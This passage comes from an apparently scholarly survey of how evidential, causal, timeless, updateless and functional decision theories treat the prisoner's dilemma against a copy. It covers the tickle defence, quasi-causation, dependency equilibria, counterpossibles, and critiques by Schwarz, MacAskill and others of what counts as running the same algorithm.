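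Suppose half of a population has the lesion. Cigarette cravings affect 80 per cent of people with the lesion and 20 per cent of people without it. Of those with a craving, 90 per cent smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those without one, whether or not they have the lesion. Then 74 per cent of smokers have the lesion, but only 26 per cent of non-smokers do. Among people with a craving, however, 80 per cent have the lesion whether or not they smoke. If you already know that you have the craving, you should put your chance of having the lesion at 80 per cent whatever you do, so EDT permits smoking.

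The forum discussion *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* includes one contributor's related argument that abstaining because you can't stand tobacco is good news about your health, while abstaining despite enjoying it, in order to avoid cancer, is neutral news, because people who do that fare as badly as lifelong smokers. The contributor adds that this kind of reasoning cannot justify defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

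The tickle defence works only if the lesion acts entirely through motives you can recognise. If the lesion also made people with the same craving more likely to decide to smoke, your decision would still be evidence of the lesion after you had noticed the craving, and under EDT you should abstain.

### Whether knowing your motives breaks the link

The tickle defence can remove the correlation between two players who merely have similar temperaments. Suppose half of all sibling pairs are friendly and half are wary. Friendly siblings each cooperate 90 per cent of the time and wary ones 10 per cent, and nothing else connects their choices. Someone who does not know which kind she is should expect her sibling to make the same choice as her 82 per cent of the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this makes cooperating the better choice under EDT.

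If she knows that she is friendly, she already expects her sibling to cooperate 90 per cent of the time, and her own choice does not change this. She therefore expects 2.7 from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting, so under EDT she should defect. Buresh reasoned in the same way when he used his inclinations to estimate how many others would cooperate and then held that number fixed.

An exact copy shares your inclinations too, but its choice also depends on how it reasons from them. You may both be friendly, want the money and understand the game, and still not have worked out whether to cooperate. The copy will reach whichever decision you reach, so your choice is evidence of its choice even if you already know the inclinations you share.

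Eells also developed his defence for agents who learn about themselves while they deliberate. By the time you act, you may be almost certain of what you will do, so doing it gives you little new evidence. If you are 99 per cent sure that you will cooperate with an exact copy, you are also 99 per cent sure that it will cooperate, and it may seem safe to defect at the last moment.

But the copy can have the same thought at the same moment. In the 1 per cent of cases where you defect, it defects too, so you should still expect 1 from defecting and 3 from cooperating. You could expect to gain by defecting only if your last-minute changes of mind were independent of the copy's, as they might be if your hand slipped. A copy should share any change of mind that results from reasoning about the game.

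The tickle defence therefore lets EDT recommend smoking in the usual lesion case without also recommending defection against an exact copy. Whether it recommends defection against an imperfect copy depends on why the two players usually match. The formula requires the probability of matching given everything you know about yourself, which may be much lower than the rate at which similar people match.

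### Ensuring something without causing it

Some philosophers who would cooperate with a copy dislike resting the case on evidence alone. In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), John Leslie imagines a deterministic, perfectly symmetric universe with his double in the other half. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, his double does the same. Leslie does not cause the second throw, because his double's own hand moves that stone. But he can ensure it, in the sense that if he were to throw, his double would too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causation".

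Leslie then considers a prisoner's dilemma against a computer replica of himself, with payoffs in minutes of freedom instead of the standard sums. He can see the replica on a screen, and when he bites his tongue and waves his arms, it does the same. After this test, he thinks the sensible thing is to cooperate.

To show what is wrong with the dominance argument, Leslie replaces the replica with an actor who tries to copy his every move and occasionally fails. The payoffs are unchanged, so defecting still earns an extra thousand minutes whatever the actor does. But defecting would be foolish, because the actor would almost certainly defect too. Dominance reasoning fails here, as it does in the bicycle lock case.

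Causal theorists agree about the actor but say the replica's case is different, since your choice has no effect on the replica. Leslie answers that quasi-causation guarantees a result just as well as causation does, and that guaranteeing the result is what matters when you choose. A causal theorist can also reject his claim about what the double would have done. When she imagines Leslie throwing a stone that he did not throw, she changes his act but not the double's.

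Leslie's idea also gives him a different answer to the smoking case. If you and your identical twin share genes that make people smoke, your smoking can quasi-cause your twin to smoke. He denies that it can quasi-cause your twin to have those genes or to develop a disease they produce. Quasi-causation connects behaviours that have similar causes, and does not extend to the causes themselves.

This gives the verdicts that most people who cooperate with copies want, but the restriction needs more defence than Leslie provides. In a deterministic world, your act may be as reliable a sign of its own earlier causes as of your double's act. If ensuring something only requires that it would be true if you acted, it is not obvious why you can ensure your double's act but not the causes of your own.

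Leslie extends his argument to imperfect copies. He would cooperate with a replica whose choice matches his 92 per cent of the time, and he rejects Nozick's suggestion that everyone would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time. He calculates that if defecting against a cooperator earned one extra minute on top of a million, a matching probability above 0.5000005 would be enough to justify cooperating.

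The sibling example suggests that the cause of a computer's errors may matter, though he sees no important difference between a computer that errs 8 per cent of the time because its electricity supply is irregular and one that errs as often because its model of him is crude. A computer with a good model follows his reasoning to its end unless the power fails. A crude model might capture only his general temperament, in which case his final choice would be weak evidence of what the computer does.

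Leslie also applies quasi-causation to voting. A Democrat who gets out of bed to vote may ensure that many similar Democrats do so too, though he admits that she may also bring out some Republicans who resemble her.

### Equilibria between dependent choices

Spohn instead changes the idea of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, the players' choices are statistically independent. The game theorist Robert Aumann allowed them to be correlated. A device picks a pair of acts at random, each player learns only her own act, and the pair of choices is in equilibrium if neither player can gain by departing from her act. But a player who considers departing still holds her expectations about the other player fixed, so mutual defection remains the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

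In Spohn's dependency equilibrium, a player's expectations about the other player can vary with her own act. The definition starts from a joint probability distribution over the four outcomes. For each act a, a player calculates

EU(a) = Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b),

where b is the other player's act and u is her own utility. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every act that either player performs with positive probability has the highest conditional expected utility available to that player.

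Spohn works with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In one of his equilibria, each player is as likely to cooperate as to defect, and their acts match with probability 3/4. Both acts then have an expected utility of 1.5, so neither player has reason to prefer one. The matching threshold for these payoffs is therefore 3/4.

Mutual cooperation is harder to fit into the definition, because if nobody ever defects, the probability of what the other player does given that you defect is undefined. Spohn solves this with a sequence of distributions in which every outcome is possible and mutual cooperation becomes ever more likely. One distribution, for example, could give mutual defection a probability of 1 per cent and each unequal outcome 0.01 per cent. A cooperator then expects almost 2 and a defector about 1.02. If the probabilities of the unequal outcomes shrink towards zero faster than that of mutual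 defection, cooperating stays better all the way to the limit.

By this definition, mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium in every prisoner's dilemma. The players' payoffs can differ, so Spohn's idea covers games where a symmetry argument is hard to apply. It also explains how two players who each maximise conditional expected utility can both cooperate without either having reason to change.

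But every Nash equilibrium, including mutual defection, is also a dependency equilibrium, so Spohn's definition permits cooperation without requiring it. He points out that joint cooperation is at least as good for both players as any other dependency equilibrium in this game, but that is a reason to prefer it only if the players can expect to reach it together. The definition also requires only that some suitable sequence exists. It does not show that two actual players are connected so that one would probably defect if the other did.

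Spohn, who had defended two-boxing since 1978, knew that his proposal looked like "causal nonsense" because each player's act seemed to depend on the other's. He replies that the players need not believe in a causal loop, because a common cause can connect their acts. The players' decision situations, meaning the beliefs and desires from which they act, may be jointly caused and "entangled". He develops this at greater length in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003).

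Spohn adds that each player is free to break the entanglement, in which case she defects. A causal theorist will ask why she shouldn't, if she could collect 3 instead of 2 while the other player kept cooperating. A player facing an exact copy cannot break the entanglement alone, because whatever leads her to try will lead the copy to try too.

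## How the timeless family reaches cooperation

Agents of the timeless family cooperate with a copy because they choose between the possible outputs of their decision algorithm. Such an agent works out what would follow if her algorithm returned "cooperate", rather than what would follow if her hand moved the switch. The copy runs the same algorithm, so if it returns "cooperate", both switches move and she gets $1,000,000.

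An algorithm here is a fixed procedure that takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Many brains or computers can run the same algorithm, just as many people can do the same sum, and they must all get the same result from the same inputs. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the rule for choosing in a 2009 forum post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". He added that this covers every other copy and simulation of the computation.

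### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares use two calculators to explain the link between copies. The calculators are on opposite sides of the globe, both work properly, and both are computing 6288 + 1048. If you see one show 7336, you can be fairly sure the other does too, even if their designs differ and no signal passes between them, because both displays depend on the answer to the same sum. They call this subjunctive dependence. When two systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function.

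Suppose a scribe in Paris watches one of the calculators and writes down what it shows. Her note depends causally on the calculator, because she would have written something different if the display had been different. It also depends subjunctively on the sum. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. The two calculators are subjunctively dependent but not causally dependent, since neither affects the other.

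Mere correlation is weaker than either. Suppose the Paris calculator and a calculator in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the scribe had bought a green one, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink.

Humans and aliens could discover arithmetic separately and build calculators at opposite ends of the universe, and these calculators would still agree. Their agreement wouldn't require a common cause, such as the history that any two calculators on Earth largely share. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the relation between calculators need not be causal. They take no position on what kind of thing a computation is.

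A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still defect, because subjunctive dependence only describes the link between the copies. An agent needs a further rule to take that link into account when deciding.

### From updateless to functional decision theory

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. He models the agent as a program that takes everything it remembers and perceives as input and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program in one or more places. The agent considers how the larger program would turn out if its own program returned one output instead of another. In the twin case, the larger program runs the agent's program twice, once in each room, so any output appears in both rooms. The same is true if the copy's program is written differently but is logically equivalent.

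Dai's first version chose an output for the input that the agent had actually received. He later revised it to choose a whole mapping from inputs to outputs, often called a policy. As McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets it out, the agent calculates for each mapping f

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where E ranges over the possible histories of the world and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best mapping and then looks up what that mapping prescribes for its input. It never uses the input to revise its probabilities first, which is why the theory is called updateless.

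Hofstadter's telegram puzzle shows why mappings can matter. In the puzzle, a player wins if she alone among twenty players sends a telegram. Suppose the players are copies, and each receives a different number from 1 to 20. The mapping "send a telegram only if your number is 1" guarantees exactly one winner. It gives a player who has not yet seen her number a 5 per cent chance of winning, compared with nearly 2 per cent if each player instead sends with a probability of 1 in 20. A copy who chose an act only for her own number would have to guess what the algorithm does with the other nineteen. In the ordinary twin case both players have the same input, so choosing an output is equivalent to choosing a mapping.

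*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* separates two ideas in Dai's theory: choosing policies, and changing the logical output of the algorithm instead of the physical output of the hardware. Only the second is needed for cooperation with an exact copy. A causal theory that chose policies would still hold the copy's policy fixed and defect.

Yudkowsky had been working on timeless decision theory (TDT) separately and published the full version in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). He begins with the diagrams that causal theorists use, in which nodes stand for facts and arrows for influence, and adds nodes for the results of computations.

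*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* argues for these extra nodes using the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose you know the exact physical state of each but have not done the multiplication. By the usual rules for causal diagrams, once you know everything that leads to the two displays, you should learn nothing more about one from seeing the other. Yet if someone tells you that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too. You must still be uncertain about something the displays share, and the only candidate is the answer to the multiplication. Yudkowsky therefore gives the answer its own node, with an arrow to each display. If two of three slightly unreliable calculators showed 56,088 and the third showed 56,086, you would treat all three as evidence about that node.

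An agent's decision gets a node in the same way, and she compares her options by setting that node to each value in turn. Yudkowsky presents this as a formal version of superrationality. Under Hofstadter's argument, a causal theorist could still say that the shared answer is to defect. TDT fills this gap with an explicit rule that a player should evaluate each possible answer as if she were setting it for everyone who computes it. The causal theorist will reject that rule.

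Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017, keeps TDT's diagrams but treats observations more as UDT does. When an FDT agent observes something, she sets the node for her algorithm's output on that observation. She does not rule out the worlds in which she would have observed something else.

This makes a difference in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, has put a million dollars in the second box if and only if she expects the agent to leave the thousand dollars in the first box on seeing the million. Causal and evidential agents who see the million take both boxes, since they know the money is there. An FDT agent leaves the thousand, because she compares the two possible outputs of her algorithm for the case in which the second box is full. Assuming that she would take the thousand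 if she saw an empty box, she expects $990,010 if the output is to leave the thousand and $11,000 if it is to take both boxes, because the second box would then probably have been empty. Many people who would cooperate with a copy find this choice hard to accept, but they can reject it and still cooperate, because in the twin case neither player observes anything about the other's choice.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) restates FDT in terms closer to those of academic decision theory. Causal theorists often describe an agent's uncertainty as uncertainty about which list of conditionals is true, with each conditional saying what would happen if she performed a particular act. Levinstein and Soares replace "if I performed this act" with "if my algorithm returned this act". Their slogan is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." They also allow for an agent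 who is unsure which diagram describes her situation, weighting each diagram's result by the probability that the diagram is correct.

They argue mainly from cases other than the twin case and Newcomb's problem, because intuitions about those two are divided. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. Yesterday he perfectly predicted whether you would be in Damascus or Aleppo, and he must go to the city he predicted. Surviving is worth $1,000 to you, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1. A causal agent who expects to stay in Damascus thinks she would survive by fleeing, and one who expects to flee thinks she would survive by staying. On James Joyce's account, she deliberates until she is 50.05 per cent confident of staying, and may then choose either city. An FDT agent reasons that Death's location changes with her own output, so she will die in either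 city. She therefore stays and saves the dollar.

Levinstein and Soares then add a third option, climbing Mount Olympus. Dying there is worth $500 overall, because the conversation with the gods that follows more than makes up for the climb. Surviving there is worth minus $1. Wherever Death is, staying in Damascus is better than climbing, so climbing is dominated for a causal agent. An FDT agent climbs, since she expects $500 on the mountain and nothing in either city.

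The Olympus case has the same structure as the dominance argument against cooperating. In both, the dominated option looks worse only because the comparison includes outcomes in which a perfect predictor errs or an exact copy chooses differently from the agent. Someone unpersuaded by this objection in the twin case can consistently remain unpersuaded on Olympus, but choosing certain death with nothing over certain death with $500 is harder to accept.

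### The formula applied to the twin case

The FDT formula differs from CDT's, Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o), only in what the agent sets:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(F = a)) × U(o),

where F is the output of the agent's decision function on her present inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares write F out in full, as the value of FDT given the agent's probabilities and her diagram. This makes the formula refer to itself, since the agent uses F while she is still working out what F is. They consider this harmless. She can have a label for an answer before she knows the answer, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows that a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

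With the standard sums, the calculation for an exact copy goes as follows.

1. The agent draws a diagram with four nodes: F, her act, the copy's act and her payoff. Arrows run from F to both acts, and from both acts to the payoff.
2. She chooses which node to set. Under FDT this is F.
3. She sets F to "cooperate". Both acts lie downstream of F, so both become "cooperate". Her expected utility is $1,000,000.
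4. She sets F to "defect". Both acts become "defect", and her expected utility is $1,000.
5. She compares the two sums and cooperates.

A causal agent can draw the same diagram, but she sets the node for her own act. Her act does not affect the copy's, so the copy's probability q of cooperating stays the same.

| | Node the agent sets | Probability that the copy cooperates | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
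|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Her act | q, whichever act she considers | $1,000,000 × q | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 |
| FDT | F | 1 if F is "cooperate", 0 if F is "defect" | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

An FDT agent who has done this calculation is almost certain that the copy will cooperate, but this gives her no reason to defect at the last moment. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain for Newcomb's problem, she does not use her confidence about the value of F when she compares her options. To evaluate defecting, she must again set F to "defect", which also changes the copy's act.

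They answer the dominance argument in a similar way. They argue that imagining your act changing while the function's output stays the same is like imagining a working calculator showing 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum still equals 7336. They add that every method of working out what would happen under each option has its own notion of dominance. If you let the copy's act vary with F, cooperating comes out ahead in every case you consider. The dominance argument therefore restates CDT's method rather than supporting it independently, though this does not show that the method is wrong. The same is true of FDT's version of dominance and FDT's method.

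### When the three theories agree

In most everyday decisions CDT, EDT and FDT recommend the same act. Yudkowsky and Soares give a condition that guarantees this: every correlation between the agent's act and anything else must exist because the act causes it. The only exception is the correlation between the act and F, which the act depends on. If V is the agent's payoff, then

E(V | a) = E(V | do(a)) = E(V | do(F = a)).

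Locking a bicycle is a case of this kind if the lock is the only link between your choice and the chance of theft. The chance then falls by the same amount whether you learn that you locked it, make yourself lock it, or have your algorithm return "lock it".

The twin case violates the condition because the copy's act is perfectly correlated with yours, but you do not cause it. CDT therefore differs from EDT and FDT, which give the same figures here but can give different ones in other cases.

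They lead to different choices in XOR blackmail, a case both FDT papers use. An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. The agent receives the letter, which explains all this.

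Given that she has the letter, paying proves that she has no termites, so an evidential agent expects to lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing, and she pays. Under FDT, her algorithm's output affects whether the predictor sends the letter but not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is t, she expects to lose $1,000,000 × t by refusing and $1,000 more than that by paying, so she refuses. A causal agent also refuses, although the condition for agreement fails here as well. The condition is therefore sufficient for the theories to agree, but not necessary.

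The tickle defence does not help the evidential agent in this case, because even if she knows all her own motives, the letter still links paying with having no termites. An FDT agent who cooperates with a copy is not committed to paying for every kind of good news, because the copy's act depends on the same function as hers, while the presence of termites does not.

EDT also has trouble with agents who are sure what they will do. If an evidential agent gives cooperating a probability of zero, the conditional expected utility of cooperating is undefined, and she cannot consider it. A tiny probability can be just as bad. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who may take $1 or $100 and believes she would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had struck her brain. She would then need a $1,000 check-up. Taking the $100 is therefore evidence of a $900 loss, so under EDT she takes the $1. An FDT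 agent sets F without asking what would have made her behave unusually, and takes the $100.

### Supposing what is logically impossible

FDT has a technical difficulty that CDT does not share. If an algorithm returns "cooperate" on certain inputs, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. An FDT agent who evaluates defecting must therefore suppose that the algorithm returns something it cannot return. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a counterpossible.

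In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If the algorithm in fact cooperates, then "if it defects, I get $1,000" is true, but so is "if it defects, I get a billion dollars". The agent needs a way to accept the first statement and reject the second.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of reasoning about logically impossible cases the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, but they consider it "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false without knowing whether it is, although either the conjecture or its denial is presumably a contradiction. They add that people notice when someone is predicting them and take this into account, and that an FDT agent needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, about how the things that depend on her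 algorithm would change with its output.

They also argue that causal theorists have a similar problem, since a deterministic agent can perform only one act and CDT still asks her to imagine performing others. This is a fair point against anyone who objects to imagining impossible choices as such. But the two cases are not quite alike, because the state of the world is what rules out the deterministic agent's other acts. One can consistently describe a world with a slightly different past in which she performs them, but no change to the past makes a function return a different value for the same input.

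The formula with do(F = a) takes the diagram as given, so it leaves open how to determine which arrows leave F. Once the diagram has an arrow from F to the copy's act, the calculation is routine. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for the arrows from F. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory", and they are not sure that Pearl's framework can solve it. Yudkowsky had listed similar gaps for TDT in 2009, including how to draw diagrams for computations that reason about one another without simulating each other exactly.

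### Attempts to solve the problem

An earlier approach, described by Soares and Fallenstein (2015) in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, uses no diagrams. It is a version of UDT that searches for proofs, and the paper applies it to the twin case with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The procedure goes through the payoffs from best to worst. For each one, it looks for a proof in standard arithmetic that the agent gets that payoff if its program returns "cooperate", and then for a proof that it does so if the program returns "defect". It returns the first act for which it finds a proof. It finds none for a payoff of 3, since the copy would have to act differently from the agent. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, because the two programs are identical, so it cooperates.

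The procedure can give bad advice to another program. For example, suppose a program always chooses "low" from the options "high", "medium" and "low", which pay 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic can prove that the program does not choose "medium". Because anything follows from a false supposition, arithmetic can also prove that if the program chooses "medium", it gets 3. The procedure may then name "medium" as the best option, although "high" pays more.

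This does not happen when the procedure evaluates its own options. Suppose arithmetic could prove that the procedure does not cooperate. It could then prove that if the procedure cooperates, the payoff is 3. The procedure checks that claim first, so it would cooperate, and arithmetic would have proved something false. Soares and Fallenstein, who credit this argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, still find it troubling that the method works for the agent itself but fails for other programs.

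No computer can always determine whether a proof exists, so the procedure defines a good choice but cannot be run. It also works only with certainties. To handle a copy that matches 80 per cent of the time, the agent would need the probability of each payoff given a logical statement that may be false, which brings back the original problem. Soares and Fallenstein doubt whether a satisfactory general method exists.

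Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) presses the objection further in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He notes that mathematicians sometimes suppose impossible things, such as a largest prime, but they do it to derive a contradiction. If an FDT agent reasoned that way about her own algorithm, she could conclude anything.

He also argues that her probabilities would become incoherent. While she supposes that her algorithm defects, she presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which may entail that it does not defect. She would then be certain of the premises but reject what follows from them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected-utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs, applies to FDT as well, but the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

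Schwarz's remaining worry is that a supposition about a function covers every occasion on which anyone computes it, whereas a supposition about an act concerns one event at one time. It is unclear whether an algorithm that defected here would still do what it actually does in other problems. If it wouldn't, you might choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of a different act in another one.

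He wonders why the agent could not instead suppose something possible, such as "I am the kind of agent who cooperates in this problem". Yudkowsky and Soares consider a related proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They reply that in Newcomb's problem she would also have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the new one, which is again impossible. This reply seems weaker in the twin case. Two agents of the same kind could both have been of another kind without contradiction, and an agent could compare those two possibilities. To do so, she would have to assume that the twins stay alike when their kind changes. A causal theorist would object to that assumption, but not on the grounds that it is logically impossible.

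Levinstein and Soares said in 2020 that there was as yet no full theory of such conditionals, or of when two algorithms are similar enough to vary together. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) adds nodes for the mechanisms behind an agent's choices and uses them to distinguish CDT, EDT and FDT. This makes the differences between the theories clearer, but someone still has to supply the right graph.

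Lewis's 1973 account of conditionals makes every counterpossible (a conditional with an impossible "if" clause) automatically true, so the agent could not tell the useful ones from the rest. In 1997 Daniel Nolan proposed also allowing impossible worlds, which lets some counterpossibles be false. Rohan French, Patrick Girard and David Ripley examined in 2022 how far one can do this within classical logic, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) belongs to the same line of research. A logic in which some counterpossibles are false would answer Schwarz's worry that anything follows, but the agent would still need a way to determine which impossible world to consider, and so what else would be different if her algorithm defected.

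An agent who faces an exact copy can manage with much less. While she is deliberating, she does not know what her algorithm will return, so both outputs are possible as far as she can tell. She does know that the copy's output will match hers. She can therefore treat each output in turn as information about a calculation she has not finished. Some supporters of FDT hope to define the whole theory this way, which Yudkowsky and Soares call an evidential version of FDT. The missing theory matters more when the other player runs a different program that only resembles hers, or relies on a rough model of her, because she then has to work out how much of the other player's behaviour would change with her output.

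## When two agents count as running the same algorithm

An agent who follows timeless decision theory or a related theory cooperates with an exact copy of herself because the same algorithm produces both choices. Few real opponents are exact copies. Whether she should also cooperate with someone who only reasons similarly depends on what counts as running the same algorithm.

### Five things the players might share

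Writers on copies use "the same algorithm" for at least five relations, and the arguments for cooperating rely on different ones.

| What the players share | Example | Argument that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Code and input | Two runs of one program on the same data | The proof-searching version of UDT, in its simplest form |
| The function from inputs to outputs | Two programs that sort lists by different steps | FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it |
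| The procedure for this problem only | Two people who do the same sum but agree on little else | Hofstadter's symmetry argument |
| A decision theory | Two followers of FDT with different beliefs | FDT as Schwarz reads it |
| Behaviour | Two players who usually choose alike | EDT |

For Yudkowsky and Soares, two players can run the same algorithm even if they reach its output by different steps, as can the two calculators in their example. Players who compute the same function can still choose differently if they know different things, because the function's inputs include each player's probabilities and diagram.

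Following the same decision theory guarantees even less, since two followers of FDT may hold different beliefs or one may make a mistake. Sharing a theory is also not in itself a reason to cooperate, because two followers of CDT both defect.

Schwarz nevertheless takes an FDT agent to evaluate an act by supposing that FDT recommends it to everyone who follows FDT. His example is a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make his life miserable, but he values existing, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, so under FDT he has them. On a narrower reading, the son's output would settle the father's choice only if the two also shared the relevant beliefs and aims.

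Soares argues that the algorithm two agents share can be far smaller than a whole mind. An exact duplicate of you would draw the same picture, however odd. A stranger would not, but may still settle a simple game by the same reasoning as you. Soares uses the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but either can safely catch a hare alone. Two people can each recognise the game, make the same short calculation and reach the same answer. In his view, the calculation they share controls both their acts, so neither person controls the other.

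The number of people who share a player's procedure depends partly on how she decides. If she considers only the game's four payoffs, her personality has little effect on her choice, and more people will share her procedure. If she is still wavering between decision theories, her temperament or the last argument she heard may sway her, and fewer people will waver in the same way.

### Whether any fact settles what a system computes

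All of this assumes there is a fact about which algorithm a brain or computer runs. William MacAskill (2019) denies this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the foreign sign means "negative", the foreign calculator computes each sum and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms. If the sign means "positive", they run the same algorithm and write the answer differently. MacAskill argues that nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is correct. He concludes that there is also no fact about whether a predictor who simulates you is running your algorithm, and so no fact about what you should do under FDT.

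Some philosophers hold that a system runs an algorithm if its physical states can be mapped onto the algorithm's steps. MacAskill replies that such mappings are too easy to find. If some process in the US economy happened to map onto the algorithm of an agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT), she would have to suppose that the economy changed with her choice, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to a game between two prisoners.

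*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a forum post from 2026, answers the calculator example by treating two functions as equivalent if one can be relabelled as the other. If f is one player's function and g is the other's, the post requires a reversible relabelling φ such that

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for the inputs x that matter. For the calculators, φ leaves the sums alone and adds or removes a minus sign on the answers. The two displays then vary together whichever way one reads the sign.

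In a prisoner's dilemma, the agent also has to know which relabelling connects the players. Suppose the other player always does the opposite of what you do. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns your function into hers, so the two are equivalent in this sense. But you should defect, because you get $1,001,000 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. The effect of the other player's switch on your payoff is a fact about the game and does not depend on how anyone interprets her symbols. This seems to me to answer the calculator example, but not the worry about the economy.

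The post deals with the economy by restricting the agent to matches she can find, test and gain from. She starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then looks for processes whose outputs match hers under some relabelling, and weights each by the probability that the match is real. If acting on the best match has a higher expected value than the CDT act, she acts on it. Nobody has found a usable match between a person's brain and the US economy, so she ignores the economy. A match may cover only part of what two systems do. For example, two negotiators from the same culture might respond alike only to an insultingly low offer.

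Abram Demski, commenting on MacAskill's critique, suggests that what would have happened under another output may be subjective, as many people think probabilities are. He says he needs facts about computation anyway, because he thinks whether an organism suffers depends on what it computes. But he concedes that a satisfying account of computation should not let one process run very many algorithms at once, and he calls this requirement one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

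### Why correlation may not be enough

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog raises a related objection in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). Suppose the other player is your brother, or the players are two successive versions of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In each case the two algorithms are similar but different. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no answer to whether one algorithm's output would have changed if the other had returned something different, which is mathematically impossible.

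An agent could ask instead how likely the other algorithm is to return "cooperate" given that hers does. Bentham's Bulldog objects that this turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem based its prediction only on a gene correlated with taking both boxes, an agent who reasoned this way would take one box, although FDT is supposed to recommend taking both.

Counting only correlations with other algorithms does not help. Suppose an algorithm scans people for the smoking lesion, damages the health of those who have it, and makes them more likely to smoke. The agent's output is now correlated with another algorithm's output, so she abstains from smoking, again contrary to what FDT's supporters want. They need a measure of similarity other than the correlation between two outputs, but it can't be something irrelevant, such as whether the players make similar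 jokes.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants FDT to differ from EDT about genes and lesions. It matters less for cooperation, since an evidential agent also cooperates with a sufficiently similar player. *Pragmatic FDT* tries to preserve this difference between the theories through testing. The agent gives both systems varied inputs to see whether their outputs diverge, and she uses randomised trials to check whether a predictor is tracking decisions or only a gene. Such tests can expose a superficial likeness, but she must still judge which of the remaining correlations would survive a change in her own output.

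Bentham's Bulldog also describes a puzzle about a player who has been psychologically identical to you until now and defects. If you defect too, you seem to be running the same algorithm, so you should cooperate. But if you cooperate, you are running different algorithms, so you should defect. The circle depends on using the final choices to decide whether the algorithms are the same. Two players with the same deterministic code already share an algorithm before either chooses, and if they also receive the same input, one cannot cooperate while the other defects.

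### Twins in a red room and a blue room

Even when two agents run identical code, different inputs can make it unclear whether they count as running the same algorithm. Suppose you sit in a red room and your copy sits in a blue one, and you both know this. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* points out that an FDT agent considers only what FDT recommends to agents with exactly her prior probabilities, diagram and history of observations. Read literally, this lets you set the output for a red room without changing the output for a blue one, so you would defect against your copy just because the rooms are different colors.

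One solution is to choose a policy that covers both rooms. If you are equally likely to be in either, the possible policies have these values before you see the colour:

| Policy | Expected payoff, standard sums | Expected payoff, 5/3/1/0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both rooms | $1,000,000 | 3 |
| Cooperate in one room and defect in the other | $500,500 | 2.5 |
| Defect in both rooms | $1,000 | 1 |

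Cooperating in both is best. But to follow this reasoning after seeing the red walls, you have to keep evaluating the policy as if you did not know your colour.

You can avoid that step by showing that the colour makes no difference to the result. To do this, you write down the steps by which the algorithm gets from the red room to its output, and swap "red" and "blue" throughout. If the algorithm treats the two colours alike, the result is a correct record of it running in the blue room, with the same output. The same method works if the copy's program is in a language that differs from yours only in swapping capital and small letters. It fails if the colour affects the reasoning, for example because red walls make the players irritable and irritable players defect.

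### Agents who only approximate the theory

Differences in how two agents reason are harder to remove than differences in paint. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kollin (2022) argues that such differences would usually lead two real FDT agents to defect against each other. His argument applies to the version of FDT described in the previous section, in which the agent sets the node for her output.

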